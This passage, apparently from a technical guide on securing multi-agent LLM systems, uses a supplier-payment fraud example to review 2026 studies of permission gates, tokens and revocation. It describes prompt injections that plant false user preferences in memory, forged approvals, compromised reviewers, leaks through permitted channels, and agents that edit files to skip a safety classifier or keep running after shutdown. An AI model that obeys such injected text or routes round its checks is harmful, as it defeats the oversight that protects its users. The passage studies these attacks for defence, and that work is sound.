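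The error can persist in memory. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a malicious upstream agent passed on an instruction to send emails without asking the user. The receiving agent interpreted this as the user's preference and saved it to long-term memory, and the system later sent an email without confirmation. An agent reading that memory would have seen an apparent preference, with no sign of who had supplied it.

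Ordinary software placed between the agents and their tools can check every call against permissions that the agents cannot edit. Telling the executor in its prompt to be more suspicious would still leave the decision with the same model.

### A compromised reviewer in a four-agent chain

The planner–executor systems that Dong and colleagues attacked had no such gate. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, compared a similar chain with and without one. A Supervisor, written in plain code, passed each task in a fixed order to a Researcher, a Validator that reviewed it, and an Executor. The Researcher and Validator both ran on the model Gemma 4 31B. The Executor worked on a sandboxed database of 1,000 Enron email records, so the team could see whether an action had changed anything.

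The test set had 60 tasks covering 13 types of action, with 36 tasks labelled safe and 24 unsafe. Each condition ran the full set with three random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), for a total of 180 trials per condition.

In the first of two attacks, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and approved everything. In the second, the Validator was intact, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. For the authorisation checks, the Executor first required a signed token, a small, single-use data record that approved one task. A separate program then checked whether the policy allowed the action, regardless of the Validator's decision.

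Safin and colleagues used three main measures:

- Unsafe action rate: unsafe tasks whose action ran, divided by all unsafe tasks.
- False-block rate: safe tasks that the system blocked, divided by all safe tasks.
- Judgment bypass rate: unsafe tasks under attack in which the attack skipped or defeated the Validator's review, divided by all unsafe tasks under attack.

The last measure shows whether the reviewer failed even if a later check stopped the action.

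| Attack | Authorisation checks | Unsafe action rate | False-block rate | Judgment bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

With the Validator compromised, every unsafe action ran when the checks were off and none ran when they were on. Much of this follows from the set-up. The compromised Validator approved everything without review, so its judgment bypass rate had to be 100%, and with no other check in place, every unsafe action was bound to run. The policy in the main tests also copied the labels that the researchers used for scoring. The tests therefore show that the software could enforce the labels it was given, but not whether it could have worked them out itself.

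Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, a handwritten list of which actions may touch which records. This policy had no access to the labels, and the unsafe action rate was again 0%. However, the policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, so the result for the compromised Validator had to be the same. The same group wrote the tasks and both policies. An outside team writing rules for a real office would probably disagree with some of the labels.

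#### The signature and the policy

Safin and colleagues also tested the two parts of the authorisation check separately, against an attacker who held the secret key for signing tokens. The signature check alone did no better than no checks, while the policy check alone stopped everything the two had stopped together.

Anyone with the key can sign a valid approval for any action, and only the policy check can then stop that action. This test used only one seed, with 60 trials per condition, but more seeds would probably change little because the setup almost determines the outcomes.

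Signatures are still useful against weaker attackers. An attacker without the key can't forge an approval, and a single-use token can stop someone from reusing an old approval. Safin and colleagues did not test attackers of this kind.

#### The forged approval that blocked honest work

The forged approval in a document caused no unsafe action, even with the authorisation checks off. The Validator flagged the claim as suspicious and rejected the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones. An attacker could therefore still use a forged approval to disrupt the firm's payments to its suppliers.

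The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% in the table reflects large variation in the Validator's decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%. The fall is not a benefit of the authorisation checks, because they can only block more actions.

To reduce the false blocks, the researchers put a filter, called the Observer, between the Researcher and the Validator. It makes one extra call to the same model to find and remove claims that another agent has already approved the task or that further oversight is unnecessary. It leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The false-block rate fell from 49.1% to 7.4%.

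The filter also raised the judgment bypass rate slightly, from 0% to 4.2% (3 of the 72 unsafe trials), but the policy check stopped all three actions. Safin and colleagues think the obvious forgery had made the Validator treat every task as suspect, and that without it the Validator judged tasks on their merits and sometimes got them wrong.

The forgery was conspicuous, so the filter would probably do worse against a subtle one. The policy check doesn't depend on detecting forgeries because it never reads the document.

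### Permissions that can only narrow

In Safin and colleagues' experiment, one policy covered the whole system. A stricter approach gives each agent its own permission and lets it pass on only part of what it has, which security engineers call attenuation. A planner that may pay Harbour Print can give the executor permission to pay one Harbour Print invoice, but not to pay Harbour Paint.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, write a permission as

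G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the permission, p is the purpose, L is the kinds of data the agent may move, O is the operations it may perform, and S is the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits how many more times agents can pass the permission on, and r records whether someone has revoked it.

When an agent delegates a task, a program outside the model compares the new permission with the old one. The new purpose must be the same or narrower, each new set must be a subset of the corresponding old set, and d must be smaller. If any condition fails, the program does not create the permission. Each time an agent proposes an action, the program makes a similar comparison and confirms that the agent holds the permission.

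Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses a slightly different rule. A scope has permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, plus a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. At each handoff, the software combines the sender's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiver gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it inherits every prohibition from either. Because the receiver's permissions are the intersection of the two scopes, no handoff can add a permission.

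Muruaga also sets budgets, such as a limit on irreversible actions, and each agent inherits what earlier agents have used. A total in euros could work the same way. If the chain has paid 4,200 of the 5,000 euros, the next executor has 800 left and can't pay the second invoice for 1,300. If usage didn't carry over, the planner could give every executor a new 5,000-euro limit. The software also has to process payments one at a time, or two executors could both spend the same remaining money.

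Muruaga proves from these rules that an agent further down the chain can never have broader permissions than the agent before it, but the two can have equal permissions. If the planner has permission to pay anyone and the executor's role allows the same, the executor can also pay anyone.

### Tokens for one task and one use

A narrow permission can still cause harm if the executor uses it twice, or if an attacker copies it. A task-bound token deals with both problems. A typical version works as follows:

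1. After the gate accepts a proposal, a trusted program writes a record with the task, the exact action and arguments, an expiry time and a number that it has never used before.
2. The program signs the record with a secret key that no agent can read.
3. The executor sends the token along with its tool call.
4. Software in front of the tool checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the call with the record, and confirms that nobody has used the number.
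5. The software marks the number as used and lets the call through.

In Muruaga's system, high-impact actions need a token like this. Muruaga tried using a token with different arguments, after it had expired, after it had already been used once, and in another session. The system refused every time.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) also ties each token to the identity of one agent. A broker, a program between the agents and the tools, refuses a stolen token if a different agent presents it. An attacker who can also impersonate the original agent can still use the token, so the protection depends on how reliably the system identifies agents.

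In 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5, exactly those in its assigned subtask. More usefully, the sub-agent's reach with the broker did not depend on the size of the environment. The size of the reduction means little, because a larger environment would have made it look even better. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test with random and altered data. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

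### Permissions for a stated purpose

A payment tool can settle a supplier's invoice or send money to a fraudster, so a list of permitted tools isn't enough. DelegateGuard and Bounded Agents both add the task's purpose to the permission and fix that purpose outside the model.

#### DelegateGuard

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the lead agent delegates the formatting to another agent, which is allowed to transform the text and send it to the user. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to send its clauses to an outside address, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because that address is not a permitted destination.

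The researchers tested 45 attacks, combining five office workflows, three ways for malicious text to get in, and three kinds of violation. Each attack had a harmless counterpart, so that a system that blocked everything would do badly. Of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals, as any correct implementation would have, because each one exceeded the agent's permissions.

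In a harder test, Qwen2.5-7B could hold longer conversations and try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45, and all 45 harmless runs finished their task. All 9 leaks were in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read, so a compromised agent could include secret information in a comment it had permission to post.

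DelegateGuard's protection depends on the first permission, which a trusted program derives from the user's request. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to that permission for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard worked as before, but the permission it was enforcing was bad. They recommend adding a new outside destination to a permission only if the user confirms it or the organisation has a rule allowing it. For Harbour Print, a new bank account would count as such a destination.

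#### Bounded Agents

Muruaga has the user or their organisation declare the intent of a session before it begins. The declaration lists the resources and types of action the task needs, and any that are off limits. Ordinary software then refuses actions outside the declaration, even if the agent's general permissions would allow them.

The software also records the types of action an agent has already used in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send external email, but doing both in one session could leak the files. The firm could sensibly forbid changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier.

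Muruaga first tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 cases of direct harm, in which a single permitted action does the damage. The list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the data-theft attacks succeeded.

For a test in a working agent system, Muruaga used tasks from AgentDojo and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model were fully under the attacker's control. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the results were:

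| Attack | No protection | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the type of work | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as one the user's task required, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the list of forbidden combinations had a gap. An attacker could also avoid the combination rule by splitting the steps between two sessions, because the record resets each session.

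The Harbour Print task would be difficult for this design to handle. A firm might want to forbid reading outside mail and sending money in the same session, but the user has asked for both. Muruaga's rules let the declared intent override such a ban when the task needs both actions, and the fraudulent email could then affect the payment.

#### Costs

The checks themselves take very little time because they only compare short lists and signatures.

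| System | Time per decision | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | 1–2 microseconds | No false blocks with a correct first permission |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | About 2.6 microseconds | Not a main measure in the tests |
| Bounded Agents | 0.05 milliseconds at the median; 0.24 at the 99th percentile | 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks completed |

These times exclude the models and the network, which take far longer. The lost work is a bigger drawback than the added time. Muruaga measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 task-attack pairs. Task completion fell by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions held back only because they needed approval. Completion fell more than average in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0% and 58.8% respectively.

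DelegateGuard's lack of false blocks may be due more to its tests than to its design. Each workflow had one legitimate destination, and the researchers knew in advance what it was. When they made the first permission slightly wrong, for example by leaving out the operation for sending data, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 harmless tasks. A real firm would have to write and maintain correct permissions for work that changes every week.

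Most teams would also have to add these controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits on delegated permissions in the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. They tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, can restrict a token to one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

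### Revocation that reaches queued work

Suppose the planner queues the Harbour Print transfer for the next morning, but the user then remembers paying the invoice by card and cancels the task. If the system checked permissions only when the task started, the executor would still make the payment.

DelegateGuard links each permission to the one it came from. Revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it, and before each action the software checks that the whole chain is still active. When the executor starts the queued transfer, the software detects that someone has revoked a permission the transfer relies on and blocks it.

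Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of allowed destinations in five cases where a worker tried to finish a cancelled task. The fixed list allowed all five actions because their destinations were still on it, while DelegateGuard refused them all. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also rejects any token derived from a revoked one.

Revoking permissions doesn't stop the agents from running. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every sub-agent and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Revoking permissions and shutting down agents don't recover money that the bank has already sent.

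### The permission the Harbour Print executor should receive

Instead of the firm's bank credential, the executor should receive something like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | This executor, for this task only |
| Purpose | Pay Harbour Print's overdue invoice |
| Operation | Make one transfer |
| Payee and account | Harbour Print, at the account already in the firm's supplier record |
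| Amount | 4,200 euros, counted towards the shared limit of 5,000 |
| Uses | One |
| Expiry | End of the day |
| Passing it on | Not allowed |
| Revocation | Ends if the user cancels or the planner's permission ends |

The software that checks the permission holds the bank credential and submits the transfer. The executor never holds the credential, so it can't use it for anything else.

The account number must come from the supplier record, and a program should copy it from there. If the planner could fill in the number from the researcher's report, the permission would authorise a payment to the fraudster. Any change to the supplier record should require separate confirmation from someone who has called Harbour Print on a phone number the firm already had.

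With this permission, the executor can't pay the account in the fraudulent email, edit the supplier record, pay the same invoice twice or go over the 5,000-euro limit. If Harbour Print really has changed banks, the payment will fail or go to the old account until someone updates the record.

### When an allowed action is the wrong one

The permission would still allow a transfer for an invoice the firm had already paid by card, because the transfer matches every field. It would also allow payment for work that Harbour Print never did. The permission limits the executor to what somebody decided to allow, and that decision can be based on false information.

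Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a version of this limit for leaks. Suppose a check depends on who is acting, for what purpose, with which kind of data and where the data is going, but not on the content. If it allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow a secret one that is the same in all those respects. Their nine code-review leaks were of this kind. In a related test, a monitor that read the content stopped all leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate messages.

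Muruaga's 60.4% has a similar cause. The system checks the type of an action and the resource it acts on but leaves the arguments to other controls, so it can't distinguish a transfer of 4,200 euros from one of 2,400 euros to the same supplier. The Harbour Print permission is stricter because it fixes the amount, but someone still has to take that amount from an invoice and confirm that the firm owes it.

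## Choosing which proposals to check, and writing them so they can be checked

Confirming that the firm owes Harbour Print 4,200 euros takes time, and a system of agents may propose hundreds of actions a day. Most of these are searches, notes and drafts that could do little harm. A designer therefore has to decide which proposals to check, and make the planner write them in a form that a program or a person can check.

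### Sorting actions

Three properties matter most: whether the firm can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and how much an error would cost.

| Action | Undoing it | Reach | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Nothing to undo | None | Almost none |
| Save a draft reply | Delete the draft | The user | A minute's work |
| Email a supplier | Impossible | One outsider | Embarrassment, or a leak |
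| Change a supplier's bank details | Easy, if someone notices | Every later payment to that supplier | All of those payments |
| Transfer 4,200 euros | Only if the bank can recover the money | The firm and the supplier | Up to 4,200 euros |

If the firm can easily undo an action, it can check afterwards and repair the few mistakes it finds. Otherwise, it has to check before the action runs. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) also cites harms that can't be undone as a reason to step in before execution.

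### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong proposal runs. A check uses resources worth c and catches a share r of the wrong proposals. It also blocks a share f of the correct ones (its false-block rate), and each false block causes a loss of b in delay and rework.

Without the check, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)·f·b. The check is worth making when

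p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the average cost of checking. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| | 4,200-euro transfer | Internal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, p | 2% | 10% |
| Share caught, r | 80% | 80% |
| Loss, L | 4,200 euros | 1 euro |
| Cost of checking, c | 2 euros | 2 euros |
| False-block rate, f | 5% | 5% |
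| Cost of a false block, b | 10 euros | 1 euro |
| Loss prevented, p·r·L | 67.20 euros | 0.08 euros |
| Cost, c + (1 − p)·f·b | 2.49 euros | 2.05 euros |

The transfer is clearly worth checking and the draft isn't, even though drafts are five times as likely to be wrong in this example. The chance of error is the hardest of these numbers to know, but the decision to check the transfer barely depends on it. With the other values fixed, checking is worthwhile if more than about one transfer in 1,340 is wrong.

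The two euros are the cost of a bookkeeper's time. Other checks are much cheaper. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that code runs a check in microseconds, while a model acting as judge takes seconds and uses tokens. If a model could check the draft for 2 cents, the cost would fall to 6.5 cents and the check would barely be worth making.

False blocks can reverse that result. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a gate in its default setting blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. When its classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) screened every type of action, the gate blocked 18. Fourteen of those were the classifier's mistakes. It had been trained to recognise injected text, and it flagged ordinary file edits and emails as attacks. At that false-block rate of 36%, the 2-cent check on the draft would cost 34 cents to prevent 8 cents of loss.

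#### Declining as a third option

The test above compares checking with going straight ahead, but a system can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMV-Guard, a gate between planner and executor that chooses whether to act, check or decline. In the paper's example, an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline to ship if it can't.

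AMV-Guard was tested on cases with the same action and remembered facts, where only the size of the loss changed. It checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. No harmful action went through in the high-loss cases, compared with 64.2% when the gate did not use the size of the loss.

Wang and colleagues also show that a check has no value unless its result could change the decision. Suppose that postponing the transfer in the table would cost 50 euros. If the transfer passes the check, it still has a 0.43% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of about 18 euros, so the firm should pay. For a transfer of 42,000 euros, the expected loss after a pass would be about 180 euros. The firm should then postpone whatever the result, so it would waste the 2 euros it spends on this check. The firm needs a more reliable check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

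On ToolSandbox, a benchmark with simulated tools, AMV-Guard spent 38.3% less on checks than a policy of checking everything, and it let no harmful action through. But it carried out an approved action in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for checking everything. On AppWorld, a second benchmark, a harmful action went through in 7.89% of cases. The method also needs an estimate of each loss, and when no rule or simulator provides one, a person has to supply it.

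#### Errors that repeat

A loss estimate for one action can be too low if the agent repeats the mistake. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text on a vendor's page leads it to ignore a rival's quotes, and it pays 20% too much forty times before the monthly review. They write the expected cost per action as

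T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. With β at 1.5, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed if h is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% if h is 80% of it. If h exceeds the review cost, every action needs a review. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the formula is a guide to direction only.

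### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions in a similar way. In its auto mode, a classifier takes the place of the person who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Tier 1 lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with whatever the user's settings always allow. Auto mode suspends settings known to let the agent run arbitrary code.
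- Tier 2 lets through edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
- Tier 3 sends everything else to the classifier, including operating-system commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the starting of sub-agents.

Most actions never reach the classifier, so routine work doesn't wait for it. The classifier misses some of the dangerous actions it does check, and sorting actions into tiers adds the risk of putting a dangerous one in the wrong tier.

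Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where it was unclear what the user had permitted. Agents often edited files to get the same effect as a command the classifier would have checked. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were edits that skipped the classifier. The share may well differ in ordinary work, but any system that decides what to check by type of tool has this problem if an unchecked tool can do the same thing as a checked one.

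Some steps do harm only in combination with a later one. When Claude Code runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier has instructions to judge the script's contents. This works because the classifier checks the command that runs the script and still has the step that wrote it in its input.

Payments can be harder. Suppose the planner changes Harbour Print's bank details on Monday, a small edit that anyone could reverse. On Tuesday it proposes a transfer to the account in the supplier record, as the firm's rules require. Neither step looks unusual, and Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations would miss the pair if they fell in different sessions. It is safest to treat an edit to data that payments rely on as seriously as a payment.

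#### Actions that never reach the gate

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including direct network connections, programs left running in the background and jobs submitted to a scheduler. According to its analysis, five of these bypass every kind of gate except one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel-level gate covers nearly everything but has little information with which to assess an action. It can register that a program opened a connection, but not which account number the program sent. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the routes and relied on reasoning for the rest.

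For the Harbour Print payment, keeping the bank credential only in the software at the gate removes most of this risk, because an agent that reaches the network by another route still can't make a transfer.

### Checking the plan, each action, or both

A gate can examine the whole plan before anything runs, each action just before it runs, or both.

A reviewer checking a plan can see its purpose and all its steps at once. Suppose the plan is to find the overdue invoices, look up the account, update the supplier record and pay. The reviewer can ask why the plan updates the supplier record when the user only wanted some invoices paid. But the plan doesn't yet contain the account number, which a later step fills in, so approving the plan doesn't protect against a fraudulent number.

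By the time an action is checked, details such as the account number and amount are final, but the purpose may be missing. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Code's sub-agents, which receive a lead agent's instruction as if the user had written it. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the lead agent delegates the work, while the instruction can still be compared with the user's actual request, and again when the sub-agent returns its results.

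A model that is good at checking complete runs may be worse at checking single actions. *StepGuard* (2026) compared safety models on both tasks using F1, a score that penalises misses and false alarms. One of them, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, scored higher than the general model it came from on complete runs but lower on single actions.

The timing of the checks may matter more than their number. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a verifier that helps a coding agent choose between possible next steps. The agent resolved 76.6% of tasks when it used the verifier only in the closing phase, on 4% of steps, and 75.0% when it used the verifier at every fifth step, on 21% of steps. The difference is small and the test covered only coding, but the extra checks don't seem to have helped.

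For the Harbour Print task, both checks are worth making. The plan check can approve the steps and require the account number to come from the supplier record. The action check can then confirm that the number came from that record, as long as the system prevents changes to the approved plan between the two checks.

A guard can also examine purpose and action together. Tri-Guard, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), reads the agent's plan alongside each tool call and can send a partly unsafe plan back for revision instead of refusing it. Anthropic instead removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A planner that has misread the request will repeat the misreading in its explanation, so it seems safer to take the purpose from the user's own words.

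### One payment, written twice

Here is the Harbour Print proposal as a planner might write it in loose prose:

> Pay Harbour Print the 4,200 euros we owe them, using their latest bank details. The user has approved this and it is within the limit.

The same proposal as a structured record could look like this, with invented invoice and account numbers:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Make one bank transfer |
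| Exact target | Harbour Print, supplier 118 |
| Arguments | 4,200 euros; account ending 7731; invoice HP-2041 |
| Provenance of each argument | Amount and invoice number: invoice HP-2041. Account: email of 9 March, sender unconfirmed |
| User's words | "pay Harbour Print's overdue invoices, up to 5,000 euros in total" |
| Preconditions | The invoice is overdue; nobody has paid it; payments under this request stay within 5,000 euros; the account matches the supplier record |
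| Expected effect | The firm's balance falls by 4,200 euros and the invoice becomes "paid"; nothing else changes |
| How to undo it | Ask the bank to recall the transfer, which may fail |

The phrase "latest bank details" hides the fraud. The record gives the account number and shows that it came from an email, so a program can compare the number with the one in the supplier record, find that they differ and stop the transfer. The same comparison would catch the mistake if a planner had copied Harbour Paint's account number from the next line of the list.

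"Within the limit" is true of this payment alone, but if the firm has already paid the 1,300-euro invoice under the same request, a program that adds the two amounts gets 5,500 euros and refuses the payment. A checker who reads only "The user has approved this" will find the claim harder to dispute than one who reads the user's actual words, which cover overdue invoices but don't mention a new account. The record also requires a check for an earlier payment of the same invoice, which the prose gives nobody a reason to look for. That check will find the card payment only if someone entered it in the accounts.

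#### Filling in the fields

A program should fill in some of the fields instead of the planner. It can copy the user's words from the conversation log and record each value's source when the value enters the system. If the planner wrote the provenance field from memory, it could invent a source as easily as it could invent an account number.

Provenance is useful even to a checker that never reads the source. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent searched a list of running jobs and picked the one with the most similar name. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, which may contain injected instructions, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation for better protection against injection. A short label written by software, such as "closest name in the job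 list", might restore some of the missing information without exposing the classifier to the untrusted text.

Preconditions need evidence that a checker can obtain. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an evaluator that decides whether Claude has reached a goal but can't run commands or open files. "All tests in test/auth pass" works as a goal because the test results appear in the conversation, whereas "Finish the project" doesn't because the agent can satisfy it by claiming to have finished. For a precondition such as "nobody has paid this invoice", the checker should look in the accounts rather than rely on the planner's assurance.

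The expected effect matters because an action can do more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. One command, a deployment tool, also replaced the project's source code with a comment, and the other, a database update, also deleted three tables. Running each command in a sandbox first and reporting what changed exposed the extra effects, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. A firm could test a change to its supplier records this way, on a copy, but it couldn't test a bank transfer.

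The undo field helps decide which proposals to check, since an action that can't be reliably undone deserves more scrutiny. Filling it in also means that somebody has thought about recovery before the action runs.

A planner may leave awkward fields blank. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a scheme in which a validator audits only some proposals and spot-checks a random selection of their claims. Its rules put proposals with no checkable claims at a disadvantage, so a planner can't avoid an audit by leaving claims out. For a payment, the simplest equivalent is to refuse any record with an empty required field.

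#### What structure cannot show

A record can be complete and correctly formatted and still be false. If a fraudster changed the supplier record last month, the account in the proposal will match it. The fields show a checker where to look, but someone still has to consult a source that neither the planner nor the fraudster controls.

Some conditions are also hard to turn into code. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a rule requiring a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that only searched for a mention of a conflict would approve every disclosure that contained one. For Harbour Print, code can check "overdue" by comparing dates, but whoever ordered the printing has to judge whether "the firm is satisfied with the work".

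### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

In Xu and colleagues' VeriMAP, the planner writes the pass criteria for each subtask. It also names every input and output, so that one executor's "amount" is the same variable in the next executor's task. A criterion can be a short Python test or a plain-language instruction for a model acting as judge, and a result must meet every criterion to pass. When retries fail, the planner uses the record of the failure to replan, up to five times by default.

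Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five benchmarks: questions that require information from several news articles (MultiHopRAG), short programs (HumanEval), harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (Olympiads). They compared it with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a planner-and-executor system whose verifier checked work using only the subtask's instructions.

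| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five, but its lead over the single agent ranged from 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG to 0.4 on Olympiads. Compared with the generic verifier, the planner's own criteria added about 12 points on the harder programs and on Olympiads, but almost nothing on MultiHopRAG.

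Results with other planners were mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored 9.8 points higher on Olympiads than o3 working alone, but 6.4 points lower on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions correctly, but VeriMAP answered only 64.6% correctly when Sonnet 4 planned and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did the work. When a strong model can already do a task, splitting it up may be riskier than letting the model do it alone.

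With GPT-4.1 as planner, VeriMAP cost roughly a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. On the programming tasks, the planner wrote most of its criteria as Python tests, which kept the cost of verification down. On MultiHopRAG, it wrote nearly all of them in plain language, and checking each one required a call to a model.

The error counts are less encouraging. On Olympiads, wrong results passed the checks in 55.4% of cases, and 58.8% of the final answers were wrong. If both are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, about 94% of the wrong answers had passed. On GSM8K, all the wrong answers had passed. This is partly because VeriMAP retries whatever fails, so the errors left at the end are mostly those the checks missed. But the figures also imply that only about 42% of the Olympiads results that passed were right.

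The checks also rejected 18.6% of correct results on HumanEval and 21.6% on BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with less than 1% under the generic verifier. BigCodeBench-Hard tasks had about 14 Python tests each on average, and one mistaken test was enough to reject a correct program. These rejection rates would be large values of f in the cost test above.

#### Mistaken planners write mistaken criteria

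A planner that has confused Harbour Print with Harbour Paint will write a test that checks for Harbour Paint's account number, and a transfer to the wrong company will pass. If the planner has dropped the 5,000-euro limit, it won't write a test for the total. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker planners may write worse criteria and that badly specified criteria could reinforce flawed reasoning.

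One remedy is to take the criteria from the task instead of the plan. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the user's task before execution and list the constraints that any correct solution must satisfy, one condition at a time. After each step, the system picks out the relevant constraints and checks the result against them. RunAgent solved 81.1% of a set of calendar-scheduling problems with this checking and 75.4% without it.

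For Harbour Print, a constraint taken directly from the user's request would keep the 5,000-euro limit even if the planner's summary dropped it. That constraint wouldn't catch the wrong account number, because the request doesn't give an account number. The model that lists the constraints can also leave one out. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent accepts an unchecked answer from a model and moves on, whereas a payment system should stop.

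#### How much the executor should receive

VeriMAP's executors never receive the overall task, so they can't detect anything the planner forgot. But sending them the whole conversation would reintroduce the strangers' emails. Dong and colleagues' memory tests are inconclusive, since a shared history helped one pair of models a great deal and another not at all.

Srivastava and colleagues filter the history down to what each step needs. They give the model that checks constraints only a running summary, the step's result and the relevant constraints, because a model given the full task sometimes tried to solve the problem instead of checking the result.

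In the Harbour Print case, the executor should receive the structured record, including the user's words and the limit, but not the mail the researcher read.

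## Checking a proposal with fixed rules

Once a proposal is a structured record, ordinary code can check much of it. A deterministic gate is a program that reads the proposal and the current records, then either allows the action or refuses it with a reason. "Deterministic" means that the same proposal and the same records always lead to the same decision. The gate doesn't call a language model, so the wording of an email can't change its decision.

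The gate reads records but never changes them. If it refuses a proposal, the tool call doesn't run, and the planner receives the reason and can propose something else.

### Three rules for Harbour Print

Here is a gate for the firm's transfers, in pseudocode:

```
check_transfer(proposal, request):
    supplier = find proposal.supplier in the supplier records
    invoice  = find proposal.invoice in the accounts
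    if supplier or invoice is missing:
        refuse "no such supplier or invoice"

    # Rule 1: the account matches the supplier record
    if proposal.account != supplier.account:
        refuse "account differs from the supplier record"

    # Rule 2: the total stays within the limit
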